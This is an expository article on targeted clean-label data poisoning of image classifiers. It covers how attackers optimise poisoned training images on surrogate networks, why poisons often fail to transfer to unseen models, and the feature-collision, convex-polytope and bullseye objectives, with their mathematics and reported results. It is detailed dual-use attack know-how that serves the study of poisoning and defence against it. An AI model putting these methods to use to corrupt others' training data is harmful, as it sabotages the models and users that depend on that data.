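# Why optimized data poisons often fail on unknown models and new training runs

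## Poisoned training data and the model the attacker never sees

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters or adds a small part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model, once someone else has trained it, makes an error the attacker chose in advance. The attack is possible because developers collect data from strangers. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) mentions an image dataset with about 9 million items and a product dataset with about 233 million, both scraped from many possibly insecure sources. Datasets of that size are often infeasible to vet properly, and an attacker may only have to post some pictures online and wait for a scraper to collect them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists open-source datasets and outside data vendors as entry points.

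Some poisoning aims to ruin a model's overall accuracy, which its owner will probably notice. A targeted attack is harder to notice because the model gets one particular input wrong and behaves normally on everything else. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied a version they named clean-label, in which every altered training image still looks like its class and carries the correct label.

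*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, including frogs and ships. A network has already learned these classes from 48,000 photographs, and its owner now adapts it with 500 more, 50 for each class. The attacker wants the network to label one specific frog photograph, which is in neither set, as "ship". He cannot alter that photograph, but he can alter five of the ship photographs among the 500. An optimization program works out small changes to their pixel values that bring them close to the frog in the network's internal description of images, though to a person they still look like ships. The owner then trains the network until it fits all 500 images, including the five altered ones. Its accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changes,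 but if the attack has worked, it labels the unaltered frog "ship".

Researchers call the frog the target and "ship" the intended class. The five clean ship photographs are the base images, their altered versions are the poisons, and the network that trains on the poisons is the victim.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker without constraints could cause the same error more crudely, by putting the frog image itself into the training set under the label "ship". The network would learn it like any other example. But the attacker would need control over the labels, and anyone who looked at the picture would see the mistake. The clean-label condition rules this method out and leaves the attacker with a hard optimization problem. Understanding that problem requires knowing how a classifier learns.

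### How the victim trains

A neural network classifier is a function $F(x,\theta)$ that turns an image $x$ into a score for each class, where $\theta$ is the set of parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts the parameters to give the right label a high score, using a measure of error called the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is close to zero when the network confidently picks the right label and large when it confidently picks a wrong one.

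The gradient of the loss is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. To lower the loss, the training program computes the gradient on a small batch of images, moves the parameters a short step the opposite way, and repeats this with the next batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and one pass through the training set is an epoch. The CIFAR-10 recipe of Schwarzschild and colleagues uses batches of 128 images and trains for 200 epochs, with a step size that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. For 50,000 images, that is about 78,000 steps.

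Training is random in several ways. The parameters start from random values, and the program shuffles the images into a new order for every epoch. It also augments the images by cropping them at random and sometimes mirroring them, so the network rarely receives the same pixels twice. Two runs of the same recipe on the same data therefore end with different parameters, even if their accuracies are nearly equal. An attacker who worked out a pixel pattern on one network has to account for this randomness. The victim's program will shift or flip his poisoned ship images, and he cannot choose when they appear in training or which other images appear with them.

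Whether a poison works also depends heavily on how much of the network the victim trains. All layers except the last form the feature extractor, $\phi$, which turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers called features. In Inception-v3, an image network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer is a linear classifier, which separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of these features.

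In frozen-feature fine-tuning, the owner takes a pre-trained network, keeps $\phi$ fixed and trains only a new last layer. This is common when labeled data are scarce, and the frog experiment above used it. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the owner also starts from a pre-trained network but trains every layer. In training from scratch, the owner starts every layer at random values and trains them all.

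These regimes react to a poison in different ways. Shafahi and colleagues added a single poison to a frozen-feature task, dogs against fish, and found that the boundary in feature space rotated by 23 degrees on average, enough to put the target on the wrong side. When they tried one poison on a smaller network and trained all its layers, the boundary stayed where it was and the attack failed. The early layers had learned to tell the poison from the target, which moved the poison back among the images of its own class. Training all the layers can undo the resemblance the attacker built between poison and target, because the features are no longer fixed.

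Training from scratch gives the attacker even less to aim at, because the network starts with no useful features and the poisons help shape the ones it learns. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) reported the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained this way.

### Two optimizations, one inside the other

Geiping and colleagues write the attacker's task in a single line, which for one target reads

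$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \mathcal L\big(F(x^{t},\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The right-hand side describes the victim's ordinary training. There are $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ (500 in the frog experiment), and $\Delta_i$ is the change that the attacker makes to $x_i$, which is zero for every image except the five ships. The victim's owner, who doesn't know about the frog, looks for the parameters $\theta(\Delta)$ that minimize the average loss on the resulting images. The left-hand side describes the attacker's goal. The frog is $x^{t}$, the label "ship" is $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$, and $\mathcal C$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. He looks for the changes that minimize the trained victim's loss on the frog when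 it is labeled "ship".

The awkward part is that $\Delta$ does not appear in the attacker's loss directly. It acts only through the parameters that training produces. By the chain rule, the gradient that he needs is

$$\nabla_{\Delta}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\Delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

The second factor is easy to compute by running the frog image through the trained network and taking the gradient in the usual way. The first factor is how much each trained parameter would have differed if one pixel of one ship image had been slightly brighter.

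For simple models this question has an exact answer. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) surveys attacks of this type on support vector machines and several forms of linear regression, whose training problems an attacker can solve exactly. Fine-tuning on frozen features is also fairly tractable for the attacker, because a single linear layer has a convex loss, so a search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But when a deep network trains all its layers, its loss surface has many low points, and there is no formula for which one a run will reach. The straightforward way to compute $\partial\theta/\partial\Delta$ is to simulate the victim's training and then differentiate backwards through every step. Huang and colleagues put the number of steps at roughly 100,000 for their CIFAR-10 setting. All those steps would produce a single gradient, enough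 for one small adjustment of the poisons, and numerical errors would build up along the way. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early attempt at this method that unrolled only some of the steps, crafted one poison at a time and used a single-layer network.

Even the full computation would describe only one training run. The formula writes the victim's parameters as $\theta(\Delta)$, a function of the poisoned data alone, but they also depend on the random starting values and the order of the batches, and the attacker knows neither. Often he does not know the architecture or the training recipe either. The victim does not yet exist when he makes the poisons, because it will be trained on them. He therefore trains his own network, called a surrogate, and designs the poisons against it.

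Much fine-tuning starts from a handful of public pre-trained networks, so an attacker can sometimes download the same network that the victim will freeze and use as a feature extractor. In other settings, he has to craft the poisons on a surrogate and rely on its resemblance to a network he will never see. This can fail even when the architectures match. Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single surrogate overfitted to its weights at the epoch used to craft them, and did not cause freshly initialized networks to make the intended error.

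### Limits, knowledge and success

The set $\mathcal C$ is defined by two limits, and any claim about poisoning is hard to interpret without both. The perturbation bound, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 permits a change of about three percent of the range. Zhu and colleagues allowed a tenth of the range, or 25.5/255, in the frog experiment, which makes the word "clean" somewhat questionable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the same method and bound to an airplane photograph, the result was extremely noisy. In their main experiments, Shafahi and colleagues set no hard bound and instead penalized the distance between the poison and the base image.

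The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker may alter. A one percent budget allows five altered images in a dataset of 500 and 500 in a dataset of 50,000. Geiping and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 percent on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Realistic budgets are probably small. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and found that no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results. They also calculate that an attacker who controlled a tenth of one class in a 1,000-class dataset would hold only 0.01 percent of the data.

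Researchers divide the attacker's knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker knows the victim's exact parameters or, if the victim trains from scratch, its full training setup, though the random initialization still differs from run to run. A gray-box attacker knows only the architecture. A black-box attacker does not know even that, but may well be able to gather similar training data, as Zhu and colleagues assume. Definitions vary, however. For example, in the taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gray-box covers any partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker may query the model and see its outputs. Queries help little in poisoning, because the victim model is trained only after the attacker has finished.

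The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the trained victim model assigns the target to the intended class. If the model labels the frog a truck and truck was not the intended class, the model is wrong but the attack has failed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same criterion in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* and note that it is strictly stronger than misclassification.

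All of this describes triggerless poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also plants a pattern in the training images, such as a small colored patch, and later shows the deployed model an image with the same patch to trigger the error. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a vision system that overlooks anyone whose shirt bears a certain symbol. NIST distinguishes backdoors by the attacker's control over both training and test data. With that extra access, the attacker need not decide beforehand which image to have misclassified. He may not need a surrogate either, since almost any classifier can learn to link a patch to a label it always appears with. Goldblum and colleagues count a whole family of backdoors as model-agnostic. In the triggerless attack, no such patch links the frog to the ships, so the link has to come from the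 way a particular network represents images, and the attacker has examined only his own network.

In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, one attack's success rate fell from 85 percent to 8.5 percent when the victim used a different feature extractor from the one used to craft the poisons. Xu and colleagues ran their own tests in the white-box setting to measure the strongest threat, and noted that performance drops severely when attacks are crafted on surrogate models. Yet some poisons do work on networks their makers never saw. What must be true for poisons designed on one model to work on another?

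## What it means for a poison to transfer

Suppose that the attacker has finished his five ship poisons and that many people train networks on them. Some of these networks will label the frog "ship" and others will not. For any single network the outcome is a yes or a no, and it depends on how the owner trained it:

$$s(\Delta,\,x^{t},\,a,\,\omega,\,r,\,D)\in\{0,1\}.$$

As before, $\Delta$ stands for the changes to the ship photographs and $x^{t}$ for the frog. The other arguments are the victim's architecture $a$, random seed $\omega$, training recipe $r$ and remaining training data $D$. The recipe covers everything else about training, such as the optimizer, the number of epochs, the augmentation and which layers to train. The function equals 1 if the trained network puts the frog in the intended class.

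The attacker does not know most of these arguments, so what matters to him is an average over the victims he might face:

$$T(\Delta)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal V}\big[\,s(\Delta,\,x^{t},\,a,\,\omega,\,r,\,D)\,\big].$$

This is the transfer rate, and $\mathcal V$ gives the probability of each combination of details. The same poisons can have very different transfer rates depending on the choice of $\mathcal V$. If they fool 60 percent of the networks with one architecture and 10 percent of those with another, their transfer rate is 35 percent for an even mix and 15 percent if nine victims in ten have the second architecture. When the victim trains from scratch, even a white-box attacker's success rate is an average over seeds, because the seed still varies.

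A victim can differ from the surrogate in five ways. It may have another architecture, and so compute different features from the same pixels. It may have another seed, which changes its starting values and the order of its batches. Its owner may follow another recipe, or may have collected other training data. Finally, the target image itself may differ, because the deployed model may receive another photograph of the same frog, or a cropped copy of the one that the attacker used. (Some targets are also easier to attack than others, which is a separate source of variation.)

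These mismatches interact, so their effects do not add up. Poisons might, for example, succeed 80 percent of the time when everything matches, 40 percent with a new architecture, 60 percent with a new recipe and 10 percent with both. An experimenter who changes the architecture first will attribute 40 points of the drop to the architecture and 30 to the recipe. If she changes the recipe first, she will attribute 20 points to the recipe and 50 to the architecture. Both calculations are correct, so the drop attributed to a new architecture depends on the order of the changes.

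In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which architectures were most vulnerable depended on how the victim was trained. When victims trained only a last layer on frozen features, the networks that generalized better were more vulnerable. When victims trained all their layers, the same kind of attack almost never worked, and its highest success rate was on ResNet18, a network that should generalize worse than the others. Testing only one of these regimes would have led to the wrong conclusion about which architectures are at risk.

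### What the attacker knows and controls

The labels white-box, gray-box and black-box give little information about which mismatches an attacker faces. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe him along four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Features are the parts of the input that he knows the victim uses. A malware detector, for example, may rely on undisclosed signals, and a car's camera may capture a wider scene than the attacker expects. The algorithm dimension covers the architecture and training recipe, and the instances are the training examples he has. Leverage describes which features he can change, so it concerns control rather than knowledge. A watermark may prevent him from changing part of an image, for instance. Limited leverage narrows the choice of poisons but does not make the surrogate a worse copy of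 the victim.

To test these dimensions, Suciu and colleagues built a targeted clean-label attack called StingRay and recorded three success rates. The perceived rate is the attacker's success rate on his own surrogate. The actual rate counts successes on the victim when he launches only the attacks that worked on the surrogate, and the potential rate counts successes on the victim when he launches all of them.

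A poison can succeed far more often on the surrogate than on the victim. One of StingRay's victims was a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps from about 545,000 features. With full knowledge, StingRay succeeded in 50 percent of 1,717 attacks. When the surrogate used only a fifth of the features, the attacker perceived a 79 percent success rate, but the actual rate was 3 percent. Knowing three fifths of the features raised the actual rate only to 12 percent. Success on the surrogate therefore shows that the optimization worked, but it may not indicate whether the poison will work on the victim.

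On a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, the perceived, actual and potential rates were 78, 70 and 74 percent, even when the attacker had full knowledge. Of the 100 attacks, one per target, 8 of the 78 that worked on the attacker's copy failed on the victim, and another 4 would have worked on the victim but had failed on the copy. Suciu and colleagues traced the difference to nondeterminism in their software, which changed the order in which the network processed the images and so changed its parameters. Their scheme has no separate dimension for the seed, although randomness in training affected the result.

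They also report that success does not always rise with knowledge. On the image network, an attacker with 35,000 of the victim's 50,000 training images had a potential rate of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for an attacker with all of them. With 100 targets, a two-point difference is too small to establish much. For another surprising result, they explain that an attacker whose data only partly overlap with the victim's may build a poison from a base image that the victim never trains on. The poison then lacks the clean neighbor that would have helped it shift the boundary. Poisons may therefore depend on ordinary images that the attacker did not alter.

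### Hard victims and poor surrogates

Poisons may have a low success rate on a new architecture because it is hard to poison even for an attacker who knows it, or because the poisons exploit something peculiar to the surrogate. Comparing the new architecture with the surrogate cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that an attack succeeds 80 percent of the time on the architecture it was designed for, and the attacker then tries the same poisons on two others.

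| Victim | Success with the surrogate's poisons | Success with poisons made for this victim | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Architecture B | 20% | 25% | four fifths |
| Architecture C | 20% | 80% | one quarter |

Success drops from 80 to 20 percent in both rows, but the poisons transferred well to B and badly to C. Knowing B's architecture would have gained the attacker only five points, whereas C is easy to poison when the attacker knows its architecture. The proper control is therefore white-box success on the victim's own architecture, with the same attack method, perturbation bound, poison budget and targets.

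Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) made measurements of this kind in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, where they poisoned simple classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. Their attacks aimed to raise the overall error rate, so they measured errors across the test set rather than on one target. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularized version of each kind of classifier. Regularization penalizes large parameters, which makes a classifier's output change more smoothly with its input.

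In one test, poisons made up 5 percent of the training set, and the surrogate was a weakly regularized linear support vector machine (SVM). The poisons left the error of a strongly regularized SVM at 4 percent, the same as with clean data. White-box poisons, which are optimized against the victim itself, raised it only to 6 percent, so not knowing the victim made little difference. The surrogate's poisons also had a small effect on a weakly regularized logistic classifier, raising its error from 4 to 8 percent. But white-box poisons raised that classifier's error to 24 percent. The surrogate was a poor match for this victim, and its poisons produced only a fifth of the white-box increase.

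A white-box attack is a limited control, however, because its search can get stuck, and other poisons may do more damage. When Demontis and colleagues raised the share of poisons to 20 percent, white-box poisons brought the strongly regularized SVM to 9 percent error, while poisons made on a strongly regularized logistic classifier brought it to 26 percent. They suggest that a smoother surrogate sometimes leads the search to a better solution. The SVM had seemed hard to poison partly because the white-box attack on it was weak.

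Whether a deep network is hard to poison also depends on the attack. One version of Zhu and colleagues' attack never succeeded on a ResNet50 victim that trained all its layers. ResNet50 was among their surrogates, so an unfamiliar architecture cannot explain the failure. Another version, which worked on several layers at once, succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on every surrogate architecture, including ResNet50.

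### How adversarial examples differ

Much of the theory of transfer comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to make an already trained model misclassify them. To attack the frog classifier this way, the attacker would change the frog photograph itself and leave the ship photographs alone. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, but this doesn't mean that poisons will too.

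Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why poisoning is harder than making adversarial examples. First, the maker of an adversarial example does not know where the victim's decision boundary lies, but that boundary is already fixed. A poisoner has to predict the boundary that will form when the victim trains on the poisons. Second, an attacker can often send images to a finished model, record the labels it returns and train a surrogate to imitate it. A poisoner cannot use this method to correct his surrogate.

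An adversarial example transfers if two trained models respond similarly to a changed image. A poison changes the training dataset instead, so two training processes have to respond similarly to that change, and the resulting models then have to respond similarly to the target.

Some poisoning attacks may transfer better than some adversarial examples. Suciu and colleagues tested an established adversarial attack on handwritten digits, and it succeeded 80 percent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. Its success rate fell to 10 percent when the surrogate had one hidden layer too few, and to 20 percent when the surrogate's fully connected layers had half as many neurons. Under similar restrictions, the actual success rate of the poisoning attack StingRay on CIFAR-10 fell only from 70 percent to 65 and 67 percent, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because the image sets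 differed. StingRay also had control over the training batches, which an attacker who posts pictures online would lack. The experiment updated an already trained network with small batches in which poisons made up an eighth, a half or all of the images, whichever worked best.

### A first-order account

Demontis and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation of transfer, which is easiest to follow for an adversarial example. Let $g_v$ be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the pixels of an image, and let $g_s$ be the same gradient for the surrogate. If the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the image, the victim's loss rises by approximately

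$$\Delta\ell_v\approx\delta^{\top}g_v.$$

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a flat slope near the original image. The attacker wants the largest rise but knows only the surrogate. If he may make a change of total length $\varepsilon$, his best choice is to go straight up the surrogate's slope, with $\delta=\varepsilon\,g_s/\lVert g_s\rVert$. (Here $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, not the change to each pixel.) Substituting this choice into the first formula gives

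$$\Delta\ell_v\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s^{\top}g_v}{\lVert g_s\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g_v\rVert\cos(g_s,g_v).$$

A white-box attacker would use $g_v$ itself, which makes the cosine 1 and the gain $\varepsilon\lVert g_v\rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that transfers to the victim. A cosine of 0.2 means that a fifth of the gain transfers, and a negative cosine means that the change works against the attacker. Even 0.2 is far above chance, because two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02.

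When the change to each pixel is limited to $\varepsilon$, the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of the surrogate's gradient. Transfer then depends on whether the victim's gradient has the same sign as the surrogate's, especially at the pixels to which the victim is most sensitive.

A low success rate can mean that the victim is hard to poison or that the surrogate is poor, and the formula separates the two. A hard victim has a small gradient norm $\lVert g_v\rVert$, which limits even a white-box attacker, while a poor surrogate's gradient has a low cosine with the victim's. Demontis and colleagues found that strong regularization, which usually shrinks the gradient, made models less vulnerable, but they warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models of the same type.

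They add a third factor, which does not appear in the formula. Suppose that the attacker retrains his surrogate on a fresh sample of similar data. If the loss at a given point changes a lot from sample to sample, the surrogate has an unstable loss landscape, and a peak that he finds on it may be an accident of his sample. They measure this instability as the variance of the loss over training sets,

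$$V=\mathbb E_D[\ell^2]-\big(\mathbb E_D[\ell]\big)^2.$$

For adversarial examples, surrogates with low variance worked better. These were usually the strongly regularized ones, even when the victim was more complex.

### From one image to a whole training run

Demontis and colleagues extend the argument to poisoning by keeping the algebra and replacing the loss on an altered image with the victim's loss on clean validation data after training on the poisons. The gradients $g_s$ and $g_v$ now describe how a small change to a poison $x_p$ affects that loss through the trained parameters $\theta$.

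For simple classifiers there is a formula for this effect. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the attacker nudges $x_p$, the parameters have to move to a place where the gradient is zero again. Differentiating this condition gives

$$g=-\big(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\big)\big(\nabla_\theta^2\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

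The first factor describes how the change to the poison alters its pull on the parameters. The inverse matrix in the middle converts that change into a movement of the parameters, which is small in directions where the training loss curves steeply. The last factor measures how much the movement helps the attacker. For poisons to transfer, the product of all three must be similar for the surrogate and the victim. The same algebra would describe a targeted attack if $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ were the loss on the frog with the label "ship", which the attacker would lower instead of raising. But the experiments covered only attacks on overall accuracy.

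Those experiments used two binary classification tasks. One was telling eights from nines, with 500 clean training images, and the other was picking out one person's face among six people, with 300. The surrogates were linear and nonlinear SVMs, logistic classifiers and ridge classifiers. Small neural networks and random forests served only as victims, because Demontis and colleagues considered it an open problem to efficiently craft poisons that lower a neural network's overall accuracy.

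The account fitted poisoning much less well than adversarial examples. On the digits, the correlation between the cosine and the ratio of black-box to white-box error was 0.91 for adversarial examples and 0.31 for poisons. Squared, these correlations mean that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 83 percent of the variation for adversarial examples and 10 percent for poisons. On the faces, the correlation for poisons was also 0.31. The cosine therefore predicts how far poisons transfer, but only weakly, even between models whose gradients are easy to compute. One likely reason is that the attacks added many images and changed some of them visibly, so the flat-slope approximation no longer held.

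Variance also mattered less for poisoning, and among the SVM surrogates, higher variance was associated with better transfer. The best surrogates were generally regularized about as strongly as the victim. An attacker would therefore do better to learn something about the victim's training than to pick the smoothest surrogate.

When poisons made up a fifth of the digit training set, the neural networks' error rose from 4 percent to at most 12 percent, while one linear SVM's error reached 41 percent. Demontis and colleagues suggest that models with a large capacity can fit the poisoned images without changing how they classify the rest. This is plausible, but they ran no white-box attacks on the networks for comparison, so the smaller increase may instead mean that linear classifiers and SVMs are poor surrogates for neural networks.

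The argument has a more basic problem for deep networks trained over many epochs. The formula for $g$ assumes that training ends at a point where the gradient is zero, and that a small change to the data moves this point only slightly. The owner of a deep network may stop training before it reaches such a point, and a small early difference can lead two runs to different points. The gradients also change throughout training, so two networks whose gradients align at the first epoch may have different gradients by the fiftieth, when the poisons are still in the data. The gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues also relies on aligned gradients, but it compares gradients with respect to the parameters, which avoids computing the effect of a whole training run.

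An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's classification, so the share of attacks that succeed can differ from the share of the loss reduction that transfers. Suppose that a clean network scores the photograph 4 points higher as a frog than as a ship, and that white-box poisons would shift this difference by 10 points. With a cosine of 0.5, the poisons shift it by 5 points and the attack succeeds, but with a cosine of 0.3, they shift it by 3 points and the network still classifies the photograph as a frog. A modest loss of alignment can therefore turn nearly every success into a failure, or have no effect if the white-box shift was much larger than needed.

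The assumptions come closest to holding in fine-tuning with frozen features, where the loss is convex. There, the attacker is mainly uncertain about how the victim's feature extractor represents the poisons and the target.

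## Poisons aimed at a fixed feature space

When the victim freezes its feature extractor, the attacker need not simulate a training run. If he arranges the poisons suitably around the target in feature space, any flat boundary that puts the poisons in the intended class should put the target there too. In the frog experiment, the attack depends on the positions of six points, one for the frog and five for the altered ships. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed three rules for arranging them.

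### Three objectives

Shafahi and colleagues introduced the rule called feature collision. The attacker starts from a base image $x_b$ and looks for a poison with almost the same features as the target:

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^{t})\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the poison toward the target in feature space, the second keeps its pixels close to the base image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The search alternates between changing the pixels slightly to reduce the feature distance and moving them part of the way back toward the base image. When the victim learns to label the poison "ship", the frog should get the same label because it sits at nearly the same point in feature space.

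An attacker with $k$ poisons can make each of them collide with the target. Let $q_j=\phi(p_j)$ be the features of poison $j$ and $z=\phi(x^{t})$ those of the target. The collision loss is then the average squared distance between them:

$$L_{\text{collision}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert q_j-z\rVert^2.$$

Zhu and colleagues proposed a looser rule, the convex polytope. No single poison has to match the target, as long as some weighted average of the poisons does:

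$$L_{\text{polytope}}=\min_{c}\ \Big\lVert z-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_jq_j\Big\rVert^2,\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1.$$

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the poisons. For two points it is the line segment between them, for three a triangle, and for more points a polytope. The loss is zero whenever the target lies in the hull, including on its boundary.

The third rule comes from Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, who fixed all the weights at $1/k$. The target must now match the plain average of the poisons, which puts it at the center of the hull:

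$$L_{\text{bullseye}}=\Big\lVert z-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}q_j\Big\rVert^2.$$

These formulas are for one surrogate and omit constant factors. With several surrogates, the attacker divides each network's loss by the squared length of the target's features, so that no network dominates, and sums the results. The polytope attack may use different weights for each surrogate. Both polytope attacks also limit each pixel's change to $\varepsilon$.

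A short calculation shows how the rules are related. If $\bar q$ is the average of the poisons' features, then

$$L_{\text{collision}}=L_{\text{bullseye}}+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert q_j-\bar q\rVert^2.$$

The extra term measures how far apart the poisons are, so collision requires them to be close to each other as well as centered on the target. Bullseye requires only the centering, and the polytope rule is looser still because it also allows unequal weights. Therefore $L_{\text{polytope}}\le L_{\text{bullseye}}\le L_{\text{collision}}$. Aghakhani and colleagues point out in an appendix that fixing the polytope weights at $1/k$ gives the bullseye objective, not feature collision as Zhu and colleagues write.

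The differences are easy to see with a single feature, two poisons and a target at 0.

| Positions of the poisons | Collision loss | Bullseye loss | Polytope loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A looser rule leaves the attacker more freedom in choosing the pixels. If the attacker uses 18 surrogates with 500 features each, Collision imposes 9,000 conditions on every poison, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values. Bullseye imposes 9,000 conditions on all five poisons together, which have 15,360 pixel values. Zhu and colleagues found that when there are too many conditions, the optimizer often produces a poison in which the target is visible. When they used photographs of hooks to attack a photograph of a fish, one collision poison showed the fish's tail and another showed almost the whole fish.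 The polytope poisons had no such obvious pattern.

### Why the hull matters

The case for surrounding the target rests on a proof by Zhu and colleagues that every linear classifier labeling all the poisons "ship" will also label the target "ship" if and only if the target lies in the poisons' convex hull.

To prove the "if" part, take any linear classifier and let $m_i(v)$ be the lead of "ship" over another class $i$ at a point $v$, meaning the difference between their scores. This lead has the form $m_i(v)=a_i^{\top}v+b_i$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the differences between the two classes' weights and offsets. If $z=\sum_j c_jq_j$, then

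$$m_i(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,m_i(q_j).$$

The classifier labels every poison "ship", so all the leads on the right are positive. Their weighted average is therefore positive, so the classifier labels the target "ship" as well.

For the "only if" part, suppose the target $z$ lies outside the hull, and let $u$ be the point of the hull nearest to it. No poison $q_j$ can satisfy $(u-z)^{\top}(q_j-u)<0$, because a small step from $u$ toward that poison would stay in the hull and come closer to $z$. So a flat boundary halfway between $u$ and $z$, perpendicular to the line joining them, separates all the poisons from the target. A classifier with this boundary fits the poisons and still classifies the frog correctly.

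The guarantee holds when the target is inside the hull and the victim's classifier fits the poisons, whatever the other 495 training images are. The attack may still work when the target is outside the hull, because the proof shows only that some classifier would resist the poisons, and the victim might not learn that one.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The argument requires a classifier that is linear in the features, as in frozen-feature fine-tuning. If the victim also trains the other layers, the points move in feature space during training and the proposition no longer applies.

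The victim model must also fit the poisons. In Shafahi and colleagues' dogs-against-fish task, it was certain to do so because its last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images. If no images are duplicates, some setting of the weights fits every label, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues attacked 1,099 test images, using one collision poison for each, and every attack succeeded, even when they limited the change to each pixel to 2/255.

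The same certainty does not hold for larger tasks. Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made the victim networks overfit the 500 images, reasoning that a sensible owner trains until the network fits its data. Aghakhani and colleagues largely copied this setup, but their victim networks put only 84 percent of the poisons in the intended class. They found that attacks failed mainly because clean frog photographs were close to the target in feature space. These photographs kept the target in the frog class and sometimes caused a few of the poisons to be classified as frogs too.

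Adding poisons raised the bullseye attack's success rate from 28 percent with three to 42.5 percent with five and 57.75 percent with ten, although the bullseye loss generally did not fall. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that the extra poisons outnumbered the nearby frogs. Letting the attacker change the pixels more helped little beyond a fairly small perturbation bound. Success rose from 4.5 percent at a bound of 0.01 (as a fraction of the pixel range) to 33 percent at 0.03 and 40 percent at 0.05, but was only 43 percent at 0.3.

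The last premise is that the target lies in the hull in the victim's feature space, and it is the most doubtful one when the victim is unknown. The attacker can check it only on surrogate models. The hull of five points has at most four dimensions, while the feature space of ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512. Almost any small change in the features will therefore move the target off the hull. An attacker should not expect exact containment on an unseen network, and the guarantee alone cannot explain why polytope poisons transfer.

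### Near enough

Zhu and colleagues give a second argument for this case. Suppose an attack on some victim succeeds whenever the target is within a distance $\rho$ of where the attack aims to place it. A collision attack then needs the target to lie within $\rho$ of the nearest poison, while the polytope attack only needs it to lie within $\rho$ of some point in the poisons' convex hull. This second region is larger, so the polytope attack tolerates larger differences between networks.

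The formula for the leads shows what determines $\rho$. Let $r=z-\sum_jc_jq_j$ be the gap that remains on the victim. Then

$$m_i(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,m_i(q_j)+a_i^{\top}r.$$

The attack succeeds if the first term is large enough to outweigh the second for every other class. Dividing by the length of $a_i$ turns each lead into a distance from the boundary. The target is certainly on the ship side if the gap is shorter than the poisons' weighted average distance from the boundary, where a poison on the wrong side counts as a negative distance. The attack can therefore tolerate a larger gap when the victim's model places the poisons farther inside the ship side. If the weights are equal, four well-fitted poisons can make up for one that the victim gets wrong, but if nearly all the weight is on that one, the others contribute little.

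Distance from the boundary also helps explain why some frog images are harder to attack. In frozen-feature tests, Xu and colleagues found that collision and bullseye attacks both succeeded much less often on targets that clean networks had classified consistently throughout training. These targets probably sit deep among images of their own class, so a boundary that put them in the attacker's chosen class would also have to misclassify many clean images near them.

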